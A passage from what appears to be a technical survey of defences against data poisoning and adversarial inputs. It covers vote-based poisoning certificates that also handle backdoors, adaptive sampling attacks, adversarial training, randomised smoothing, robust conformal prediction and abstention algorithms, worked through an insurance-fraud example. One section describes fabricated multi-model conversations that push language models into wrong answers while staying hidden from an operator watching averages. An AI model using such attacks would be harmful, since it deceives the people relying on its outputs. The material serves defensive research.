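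Suppose 1,000 models vote on a claim, 700 for "genuine" and 300 for "fabricated". Each changed vote takes one from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so it narrows the gap of 400 by two. It would take 200 changed votes to produce a tie. Fewer than 200 poisoned examples therefore cannot change the result, whatever they contain and however large the training set is. In general, if the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of added or removed examples that the result is certain to withstand is

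⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the leader, and the brackets mean rounding down. For the 700 to 300 vote this gives 199 or 200. An altered example counts as two changes, because altering it amounts to removing the original from one slice and adding the new version to another.

The insurer can calculate this certificate even if its data already contain poison. If the vote on the poisoned data would withstand 199 changes, and an attacker made no more than 199, then undoing them cannot change the result, so the models would have given the same answer with clean data. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate rules out only the effect of poisoning, not ordinary mistakes. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that the method also covers backdoors,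 provided that the trigger could not fool models trained on clean data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for two image collections. The last column gives the number of training examples that could be added or removed with the vote still classifying half of the test images correctly.

| Training images | Slices | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
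|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 20 examples, and voting makes up for most of its mistakes. Photographs are harder, and with 50 slices the vote classified only 70% of them correctly. An ordinary network with a different design, which Ilyas and colleagues trained on the same collection, reached 95.3%. Using more slices made the results worse, because the models became so inaccurate that they rarely agreed by a wide margin.

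If an attacker can change only the labels, each model can learn from all the images but only the labels in its own slice. Levine and Feizi found that this raised accuracy on the photographs to 89.0% with 1,000 slices, and the vote could withstand 392 changed labels. The insurer can't rely on this version because forgers write the claims and also cause the wrong labels.

Computing time depends on the size of the models. Wang and Feizi used smaller networks for smaller slices of 1.28 million images. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network. But every prediction requires running all 16, and the time to classify 50,000 images rose from 15 seconds to as much as two minutes.

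The maximum number of slices is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples one model needs to be accurate. If the insurer has a million labelled claims and each model needs 10,000, the insurer can use about 100 slices. Even a unanimous vote would then withstand at most 50 poisoned claims, and the ring with 500 copies could corrupt every slice. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a language-model developer would need a margin of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 separate models. A fundamentally better method may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poison that any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when the individual models learn as much as possible from each example.

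### How an adversary can steer a random sample

The insurer could also have investigators check a random sample of claims for mislabelling. If the claims are fixed before the sample is drawn, Hoeffding's inequality applies to the share of sampled claims with any given property, such as being above £5,000.

This guarantee can fail if claimants learn which claims the insurer has picked while they are still submitting new ones. They often do, because an investigator has to ask them for documents. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies this problem as a game. In each round, an adversary submits an item, the sampler keeps it with a fixed probability, and the adversary sees whether it was kept before choosing the next one.

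Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary starts with 0.5 and halves the remaining range at each step, moving up if the sampler keeps the number and down if it skips it. The second number is 0.75 if the sampler keeps 0.5, and 0.25 if it doesn't. If the sampler skips 0.5, keeps 0.25 and skips 0.375, the adversary's next number is 0.3125.

Each new number is larger than everything the sampler has kept and smaller than everything it has skipped, so the final sample consists of the smallest numbers in the sequence. If the sampler keeps 100 out of 1,000, the median of the sample is about the 50th smallest number in the sequence, when it should be close to the 500th. The sampler kept every item with the same probability, whatever its value, but the sample is biased because the later numbers depend on which earlier ones it kept.

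A fraud ring could try the same thing with the amounts on its claims, so that investigators saw only the smallest. It would run out of amounts after about 20 halvings, because there are only a million whole-penny amounts up to £10,000. Continuing for 1,000 rounds would require numbers about 1,000 binary digits long. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev therefore describe the attack as theoretical, and proved that a larger sample can protect against any such adversary when the number of possible questions about the data is limited.

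Let R be the collection of sets whose shares the insurer wants to know. For claim amounts, R might contain the set of claims up to £1, the set up to £1.01, and so on. The theorem covers reservoir sampling, which maintains a random sample of fixed size by replacing old items with new ones as they arrive. With probability at least 1 − δ, every share in the sample will be within ε of the share in the full sequence if the sample size k satisfies

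k ≥ 2 (ln |R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

where |R| is the number of sets. With a million possible thresholds, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, the insurer needs a sample of about 14,000 claims. If the claims were fixed in advance, it could estimate any one of these shares with the same margin and confidence from about 740.

The logarithm of |R| appears for the same reason as in the insurer's test of 50 finished models. Because the adversary must choose each item before the sampler decides whether to keep it, the adversary has little chance of distorting the share of any one set fixed in advance. But the halving attack distorts whichever set happens to end at the largest number the sampler kept, so the sample has to be large enough for all the sets at once.

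The insurer could avoid the extra cost by hiding its choices until all the claims were in, so that the claims could not depend on them. Hiding them may be difficult when honest users also react to what a system does. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of people querying a database, who create the same dependence without intending any harm because they choose each question after reading the last answer.

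### Littlestone dimension

The formula with |R| is useless if R is infinite, as it is when amounts can be any real number. The VC dimension solves this problem for i.i.d. data, but not for fabricated inputs. The sets "all numbers up to t" have a VC dimension of only 1, because any such set that contains the larger of two numbers also contains the smaller. Even so, the halving attack defeats any sample that is small compared with the whole sequence.

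The measure that works is the Littlestone dimension, which comes from a guessing game. An adversary names an input, a learner predicts its label, and the adversary declares the prediction wrong. The adversary can continue as long as at least one rule in the class agrees with all the labels declared so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force, however well the learner plays. The adversary can choose each input based on the earlier labels, whereas the VC dimension is defined by fixing all the inputs before assigning any labels. The Littlestone dimension is therefore never smaller than the VC dimension and can be much larger.

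For thresholds, the adversary can use the halving strategy. It submits £5,000, gives it the opposite label to the one the learner predicts, and repeats this in whichever half of the range still contains possible thresholds. With a million possible thresholds, it can force 19 mistakes, because each mistake halves the number left and 2¹⁹ is the largest power of two below a million. With real-valued thresholds, it can force mistakes indefinitely, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Linear rules on real-valued features also have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is finite.

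An infinite class can also have a small Littlestone dimension. Suppose the insurer wants to know what share of claims list each possible bank account. A learner trying to identify one secret account can answer "no" until it makes a mistake. That mistake reveals the account, so the learner never makes another, and the dimension is 1 however many accounts exist.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, proved that this dimension determines whether sampling can withstand an adaptive adversary. If a collection of sets has a finite Littlestone dimension d, a random sample of size proportional to

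(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

represents all of them to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, no matter how long the sequence is or how the adversary chooses it. If d is infinite, no sample of fixed size can guarantee this. The formula has the same form as the one for fixed data, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension. For bank accounts, it is a large improvement on the formula with |R|, which keeps growing with the number of possible accounts.

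Alon and colleagues used the same methods to determine how well a model can learn when an adversary chooses every example. After T predictions, the best possible learner makes at most √(dT) more mistakes, up to a constant factor, than the best single rule in the class. If d is finite, the excess per prediction shrinks towards zero as T grows, so learning is possible without any i.i.d. assumption. But the learner must find out the true label after each prediction. When the insurer pays a forged claim and records it as genuine, it has not learned the true label, so the guarantee does not apply to a model trained on those records.

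## Training and certifying models against limited changes

Developers can prepare a model for altered inputs if they can specify in advance which alterations an adversary might make. A spammer who adds words to a message, or a policyholder who retouches a photograph, starts from an existing input and changes part of it. Most research on defences has focused on such adversaries. It has produced ways to train models that are harder to fool, and ways to prove that no change of the specified kind can alter a particular prediction.

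### Robust error

Let U(x) be the set of inputs that an adversary could submit in place of x, including x itself. U(x) could contain every small perturbation of an image, or every version of a PDF file with up to ten extra keywords. The earlier formula for robust error then becomes

rob(h, P) = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ]

where (x, y) is a random example from P. One successful alteration is enough to count the whole example as an error, so robust error is never lower than ordinary error.

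Suppose the insurer's fraudsters can change only the wording of the descriptions on their claims. The model already passes 40 of the 500 fabricated claims in the test, and rewording gets another 110 past it, raising the miss rate from 8% to 30%. Honest claimants don't disguise their claims, so the model still flags 60 genuine ones. The 150 misses and 60 false alarms give a robust error of 210 in 10,000, or 2.1%.

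Hoeffding's inequality also applies to robust error, because each test claim still scores either 0 or 1. The score is hard to work out, though, because nobody can try every rewording of a claim or every small change to a photograph. If a search finds a change that causes an error, the model is vulnerable on that example, but an unsuccessful search may only have been too weak to find one. Attacking a model therefore gives a lower bound on its robust error on the test set. An upper bound requires certificates, and examples without one count as errors.

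### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss L(θ, x, y), a smooth measure of how badly it predicts the label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead set out to

minimise over θ the average of [ largest value of L(θ, x + δ, y) over allowed changes δ ]

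The inner search looks for the worst change to each training image. It is a gradient search like the one Biggio and colleagues used against PDF scanners, but it starts from a random point within the allowed range and raises the loss instead of lowering the scanner's score. The outer fit then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. This update changes which alterations are worst, so the search has to start again for the next batch.

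The method works only as well as the inner search. The loss usually has many peaks within the allowed range, and a search that climbs one of them could miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended at different peaks of nearly the same height. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would find changes that raised the loss much further. They also found that robust networks had to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, because the boundary between classes has to avoid the whole region of allowed changes around each example.

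Their experiments can't rule out an isolated higher peak. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst change is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also reports that adversarial training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

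Models have become much better at resisting limited changes, but they still make many errors. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with each colour value allowed to change by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 46% of these images correctly under their strongest attacks. *Initial Query*, a test question for language models on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a table from about 2024 of the models that did best against a standard set of attacks. The leading model, published in 2023, scored 71.07% under attack and 93.27% on unaltered images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was about two points lower than the 95.3% scored by an ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues trained. It still misclassified about 29% of images under attack, and a stronger attack might raise that figure.

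### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same worst-case reasoning to whole distributions. The developer specifies a set of distributions that future inputs might follow, and chooses the rule whose error is lowest under the worst of them:

minimise over h the largest value of err(h, Q) over all Q in the set

Distributionally robust optimization picks the model or decision with the lowest expected loss when an adversary chooses the worst distribution from a given set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 worked out how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In machine learning, the set usually contains every distribution within some distance of the training data, and the choice of distance determines which changes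 the adversary can make.

Wasserstein distances measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Under the strictest version, a limit of r means that no probability can move further than r. The adversary then produces the worst distribution by moving each input separately to the most damaging point within distance r. Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst average loss over all distributions within this limit equals the average of each input's worst loss. Adversarial training is therefore distributionally robust optimisation with this distance.

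A different version limits the average distance. An adversary with an average of 0.1 could move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of inputs by 10 and leave the rest alone. This is closer to fraud, where most people submit honest inputs and a few submit heavily altered ones. To make the problem manageable, Sinha and colleagues replaced the limit with a price, so that changing x into z costs the adversary γ · c(x, z). The most an adversary can gain from an example is then

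φ(x, y) = largest value of [ L(θ, z, y) − γ · c(x, z) ] over all z

A loan applicant who knows the lender's rule makes the same calculation, weighing the benefit of a higher score against the cost of obtaining it. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak, which a gradient search will find.

This also produces a certificate. By the definition of φ, the loss at any altered input z is at most φ(x, y) + γ · c(x, z). Averaging over all inputs shows that if the changes cost no more than ρ on average, then

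average loss after the changes ≤ average of φ + γρ

The developer has to estimate the average of φ from a sample, which adds a margin for error. The bound is informative only for small or moderate changes because the last term grows with ρ. Lowering γ compensates for this, but eventually creates more peaks. Unlike the ratio bound, though, this bound can cover inputs that never occurred under P.

Some sets of distributions also allow invented inputs. If the adversary can replace a share r of inputs with anything, the worst error is the ordinary error plus r, the same as the total variation bound. Under the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, the adversary can replace a share r and also move every other input by up to r. When the loss counts errors, Kuhn and colleagues' formula gives the robust error plus r. With 5% of claims fabricated, the insurer learns no more about invented claims from this bound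 than from the total variation bound.

### How much more data robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that adversarially trained networks overfit. On CIFAR-10, one such network classified the training images almost perfectly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% with one.

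They explained the gap with a simple model in which each example has d features. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus random noise, and the class with the +1 can differ between features. Suppose d is 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 4, so a single feature is weak evidence of the class. A learner can classify a new input using one training example by multiplying each feature of the input by the matching feature of the example and adding up the results. The total averages 10,000 if the two belong to the same class and −10,000 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 1,700, so one training example is enough for near-perfect ordinary accuracy.

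An adversary who can change each feature by 0.5 can make nearly every answer from this rule wrong. The weights copied from the one training example are mostly noise, and their average size is about 3.3. Moving every feature against the sign of its weight lowers the total by 0.5 × 3.3 × 10,000, or about 16,500. If the learner averages ten training examples, the noise partly cancels and the average size of the weights falls to 1.3. The adversary can then lower the total by only about 6,500, and the rule is almost always right.

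Schmidt and colleagues proved that, when the noise is of the order of d^(1/4), the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly in proportion to

ε² √d

where ε is the largest change to any one feature. No learning algorithm can avoid this growth, apart from a logarithmic factor. The cost does depend on the data, however. In a second model, where every feature is either −1 or +1, a rule that first rounds each altered value back to −1 or +1 needs no extra data. This may explain why robustness came sooner for handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The two leading CIFAR-10 models in the 2024 table each trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the original training set.

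A second difficulty is choosing a good rule from a given class. With ordinary i.i.d. data, a learner can always do this for a class of finite VC dimension by minimising training error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this can fail for robust error even when the VC dimension is 1.

A small version of the construction by Montasser and colleagues has 300 possible claims, all genuine, each with many possible edited versions. For every choice of 100 claims, the class contains a rule that wrongly rejects one edited version of each of those 100 and accepts everything else. No two rules reject the same version. Only 200 of the claims ever occur, so the rule that fails only on the other 100 is perfectly robust. A learner trained on 100 of the claims that occur can discard every rule that fails on them. But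 it has no information about which of the remaining 200 possible claims occur, and any rule it picks fails on 100 of those. On average, 50 of these failures will be on claims that do occur, which is 50 out of 200, or a robust error of 25%. Montasser and colleagues extend this idea to a single class in which no amount of data is enough.

The learner can avoid this problem by taking a majority vote among any three of the rules in the example. The vote is always right because at most one of the three rejects any given version. Theorists call this improper learning because the vote is not a member of the class. Montasser and colleagues proved that improper learning achieves low robust error for every class of finite VC dimension, although their method sometimes needed an amount of data exponential in that dimension.

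The exponential requirement is unnecessary. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that if some rule in the class is perfectly robust, a much simpler vote achieves a robust error proportional to d/n, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training examples. The method randomly resamples the training data many times, trains a robust rule on each sample, and takes the majority answer. Each rule may fail on some altered version of almost every input, but usually only a small share of the rules fail on the same version.

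The number of rules needed in the vote is proportional to the "dual" VC dimension, which equals the VC dimension d for linear rules but can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1 for other classes. If d is 11, the number needed is proportional to 11 for linear rules and to as much as 4,095 for the least favourable classes. Montasser also showed that for some classes, no method built on this kind of robust training can succeed with fewer training runs than the dual dimension, even with unlimited data.

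All these theorems assume that the adversary starts from an i.i.d. draw from P and then alters it, so they don't cover fraudsters who choose which fabricated claim to start from.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training does not prove that a particular prediction is safe. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks had broken many defences that looked effective in their inventors' tests. The paper develops a certificate that works with any classifier, however large or complicated.

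Their method makes many copies of an input and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. It runs the original classifier on every copy and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability of that answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than

R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can alter the result. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For example, with noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or 1.16.

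The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with these probabilities. Moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the new cloud overlaps with the old one. With two classes, the classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After a change of length t, the original answer keeps a share of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − t/σ )

of the votes. In the example, a change of length 1 reduces this share from 99% to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 reduces it to 50%. Any other classifier with the same probabilities would keep at least as many votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a longer distance from these probabilities alone.

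Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary formula also gives a distance of 1.16 for an error rate of 1% under noise of 0.5. For an ordinary network, the formula only estimates the distance to the nearest error. Taking a vote over noisy copies of the input produces a different classifier, whose prediction is guaranteed not to change within that distance.

In practice, the probabilities must be estimated by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the 3/n rule puts p_A above 99.7% with 95% confidence, which certifies a distance of 1.37 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, the certified distance would rise only to 2.01. Each certificate takes many runs of the model and has a small chance of being wrong.

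The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classified correctly and that were certified to at least the stated distance.

| Certified distance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
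| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows certificates to cover larger changes, but it also obscures the image. These were the best results of 2019, when no other method could certify networks of this size.

Even the longest of these distances is small compared with the length of a visible edit. A change of length 1 could alter each of 1,000 pixel values by only 8 steps out of 255. Suppose the policyholder who added a stain to a carpet photograph changed a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, shifting each pixel's three colour values by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The length of that change is the square root of 7,500 × 0.09, or about 26.

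### Conformal prediction

A model can also return a set of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Conformal prediction does this for any model. As Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, the developer first sets aside n labelled examples for calibration. Each gets a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. To be right with probability 1 − α, the developer sorts the scores from low to high and finds the one at position

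⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This score becomes the threshold q. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, q is the 90th lowest score. If the new example is of the same kind as the others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct label. The argument requires only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, which is a slightly weaker condition than i.i.d. It holds however good or bad the model is, although a bad model produces large sets.

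Suppose the insurer's threshold is 0.7, so the set includes any label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being genuine, the set is {genuine} and the insurer pays the claim automatically. If the probability is 60%, the set contains both labels and the insurer sends the claim to a claims handler.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all claims. Since only 5% of claims are fabricated, the insurer could have 90% coverage overall even if every fabricated claim received the set {genuine}. It could instead set a separate threshold using only fabricated claims, but the guarantee would then hold only if future forgeries were exchangeable with the old ones, which they are not when forgers adapt to the model.

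In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) show that conformal prediction's coverage drops far below its target when an adversary makes imperceptible changes to test images. Robust versions restore the coverage guarantee for changes up to a stated size by making the prediction sets larger. They compute the lowest score each label could have had before the adversary changed the input, and include the label if that score is at most the threshold q.

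Massena and colleagues calculate this limit using networks that restrict how much a change in the input can alter the output. If changing an input by a distance ε can't alter a score by more than ε, then the unaltered score was at least the observed score minus ε. With a threshold of 0.7 and changes of up to 0.1, the robust set includes every label that scores up to 0.8. The calculation adds almost nothing to the running time, even on ImageNet. Massena and colleagues also found a mistake in earlier proofs about how much coverage ordinary conformal sets keep under attack. Their corrected method estimates that coverage from a separate set of examples.

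Earlier robust methods based on random noise required many runs of the model for each input. Zargarbashi and colleagues need only one noisy copy of each input, because they certify the coverage rate instead of each score. If coverage is β on noisy but otherwise unaltered inputs, then a change of length r can reduce it to no less than

Φ( Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ )

To compensate, the developer calibrates the model to a higher coverage target than the one it must meet under attack. With noise of 0.5 and changes of up to 0.25, a target of 96.3% guarantees 90% coverage under attack. For changes of up to 0.5, the target has to be 98.9%. The resulting prediction sets were about as small as those from an earlier method that ran the model 70 to 110 times per input. The guarantee is an average over the random noise, so it fails if the noise is fixed and the adversary can tailor the change to it.

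An approach that needs less computation is to attack the calibration examples as well. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that this can keep coverage close to its target, for example between 87% and 93% for a target of 90%, over a range of attack strengths. Attacking the calibration data more strongly shifts this range towards stronger attacks but doesn't widen it, so the developer still has to guess roughly how strong the real attack will be. Their experiments used only a one-step attack, and an adversary who searches for longer could do more damage.

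### Lost coverage in language models

Each of these robust versions assumes that the adversary changes the input by a limited amount. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, September 2026) shows how an adversary can break coverage without changing the question. Hu and Su calibrated four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then asked further questions with a fabricated conversation attached, in which several other models all gave the same wrong answer. Models exchange messages like these in systems where several of them discuss a problem.

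Coverage fell from the intended 90% to 74%. It stayed above 90% when the other models disagreed with one another or all gave the correct answer. Combining the four models' predictions did not prevent the drop, because the same false conversation misled all four in the same direction.

Coverage fell more on difficult questions than the average shows. Hu and Su found that on questions where the combined models gave the correct answer just enough probability to include it in the set, coverage fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. An adversary doesn't need to know the correct answers to exploit this. When the researchers attacked only the 10% of questions on which the combined models seemed least confident, coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, which an operator watching the average might overlook.

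Hu and Su also tested how the false conversation affected decisions, using a policy that acts automatically when the set contains one answer and otherwise asks a person. On 12% of the questions where the conversation had changed the combined models' top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. For a single model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 71%. That model was also the most confident of those tested before it received the conversation.

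Giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new inputs doesn't help here. Statisticians often use this method to correct for a change in the mix of inputs, but the mix of questions hasn't changed. Treating the conversation as part of the input doesn't help either, because the weights would then depend on how often each conversation occurs, which the adversary can change at will.

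Recalibrating on questions that included false conversations restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system acted automatically on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% with the original calibration and no attack. The recalibration also assumed that the defender knew what kind of conversation the adversary would fabricate.

### Choosing the allowed set

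These methods can provide strong protection when the developer has described the adversary's limits correctly. For example, the attack on PDF scanners by Biggio and colleagues could add keywords to a malicious file but could not remove any. Suppose a scanner's suspicion score never falls when a file gains a keyword. The scanner will still catch any malicious file it already catches, no matter how many keywords are added, so its robust miss rate equals its ordinary miss rate. The developer can prove this without using noise or a search. However, the scanner must ignore evidence that a file is harmless, such as the keyword "/Linearized", which will probably make it less accurate on ordinary files. The protection also disappears if the malware author can write a new file without the suspicious keywords.

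Protection against one set of changes may not extend to another. Gilmer and colleagues found that randomly drawn lines often fooled a digit-reading model trained against small changes to each pixel.

An invented claim is not an altered version of a real one, so it may lie far from every example on which the developers measured robust error. The insurer could still compute a certificate for it, since randomised smoothing works on any input, but the certificate would show only that similar claims get the same answer. If the model wrongly accepts the invented claim, a certificate guarantees that it will also accept close copies, so a fraud ring could reuse a successful forgery with small changes.

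Enlarging the allowed set to include every claim a handler would believe would not solve this, because a model can't distinguish a forgery from an identical genuine claim. Suppose that anyone with a fabricated claim can turn it into any believable claim, and that all genuine claims are believable. If the model accepts even one believable claim, every fraudster can submit that one, so all the fabricated claims count as errors and the robust error is at least 5%. If it accepts none, it rejects every genuine claim and its robust error is at least 95%. The lowest possible robust error is therefore 5%, which the insurer could achieve without a model by paying every claim.

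## Abstaining on inputs unlike the training data

A model that can abstain passes some claims to a person instead of labelling them, as the insurer's conformal model did when its prediction set contained both labels. Researchers call such a model a selective classifier, an idea that goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. It consists of an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs. The model returns h(x) if x is in S and abstains otherwise.

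### Why a forced answer is unsafe

Goldwasser and colleagues give two reasons why a classifier that must always answer can't be safe on arbitrary inputs. An adversary can repeat any single error, and the training data don't determine the right answer for some inputs. In the extreme case, every training claim is identical. Many rules then give the same answer for that claim but different answers for all others, and no further data from P would show which rule is right.

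The option to abstain doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose a fraud ring fabricates every claim within a certain range of amounts, and every other claim is genuine. The insurer knows that such a range exists but not where it is. If its training data include fabricated claims from £4,000 to £4,500, and the nearest genuine claims are for £3,900 and £4,620, the range must begin between £3,900 and £4,000 and end between £4,500 and £4,620. The insurer can abstain in those two gaps, answer everywhere else, and never be wrong.

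If the training claims are all genuine, the range could lie in the gap between any two neighbouring amounts. Abstaining in every gap would leave almost every new claim unanswered, honest or not, but answering in all of them would let the ring submit as many claims as it liked.

The insurer can use the new, unlabelled claims to decide where to abstain. With 10,000 training claims and 10,000 new ones from the same distribution, a typical gap receives about one new claim. If 300 land in the same gap, the insurer should abstain there. The ring's range contains no training claims, so it lies within a single gap. So an insurer that abstains in every gap with more than k new claims, and answers "genuine" elsewhere, makes at most k mistakes.

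### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, extends this reasoning to any class of rules with finite VC dimension. It takes n labelled training examples, a batch of n unlabelled new inputs and a tolerance ε, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a rule h that makes no mistakes on the training examples.
2. Consider all the rules in the class that agree with h on every training example. Find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most new inputs that the algorithm has not yet rejected.
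3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let h answer on everything that remains.

When the training claims are all genuine, h can call every claim genuine. The first c is then a range covering the new claims in the fullest gap, meaning the gap in the training data that holds the most new claims. Rejectron abstains on that range, moves to the next fullest gap, and stops when no remaining gap holds more than a fraction ε of the batch.

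The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch, so h is wrong on at most that share. This limit holds wherever the new inputs came from, even if an adversary chose them with full knowledge of h, the training data and the algorithm.

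Rejectron also rarely rejects inputs from P. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and a limited number of rules from the class describe the whole rejected region. This region contains none of the n training examples. By an argument like the one behind the VC bound, a region this simple that contains none of n draws from P must have a low probability under P. A smaller ε allows more rounds and a more complicated region, so the bound on needless rejections rises roughly in proportion to d/(nε), where d is the VC dimension.

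An ordinary training program can carry out step 2. The developer labels the training examples with h's answers and the new inputs with the opposite answers, then gives each training example n + 1 times the weight of a new input. The best-fitting rule agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with it on as many new inputs as possible.

### How much the guarantee allows

Suppose the new inputs are independent draws from any distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron wrongly answers at most a share 2ε\* of future inputs from Q and rejects at most a share ε\* of inputs from P, where

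ε\* = √( 8d ln(2n) / n ) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, ε\* is 9.9%. The theorem therefore limits rejections to about 10% and errors to about 20%. For a batch that an adversary has altered at will, a separate theorem limits both rates to about 5.9%.

Neither theorem limits how many inputs unlike P can be rejected. No useful limit is possible, because if Q and P don't overlap, it may only be safe to reject every input from Q. After the hailstorm, Rejectron could reject most of the honest claims for dented roofs.

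These figures are too weak to protect the insurer. If 5% of the batch is fabricated, the model could pass every forgery and still meet a 5.9% limit on errors. Lowering the limit on future errors to 1% would take about 60 million labelled claims and as many unlabelled ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a better algorithm can't help much in the worst case, because the total of errors and needless rejections can't fall faster than √(d/n). By comparison, an ordinary classifier's error falls roughly as d/n on i.i.d. data without noise.

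A different way of counting costs avoids this barrier. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge 1 for each mistake and a smaller amount α for each abstention, whether or not the input came from P. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data, and chooses its abstentions to minimise the cost under whichever of those rules would be worst. With a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the average cost per input is at most

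α × (share of inputs altered) + 0.36%

If an abstention counts a tenth as much as a mistake and adversaries have altered 5% of the claims, the limit on the model's loss is 0.86%. Even if all of that loss came from missed forgeries, the model would pass only about 17% of the fabricated claims. Like Rejectron, the algorithm needs a program that finds the exact best rule in the class, a problem that Kalai and Kanade note is NP-hard for many simple classes.

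Both results assume that some rule in the class is right about every claim, old and new. That assumption fails if a forgery can look identical to a genuine claim. Goldwasser and colleagues also considered the case where the best rule has an error rate of η under both distributions. No algorithm can then guarantee that its error rate and its rate of needless rejections will both be below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η is 1%.

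### The handwriting experiments

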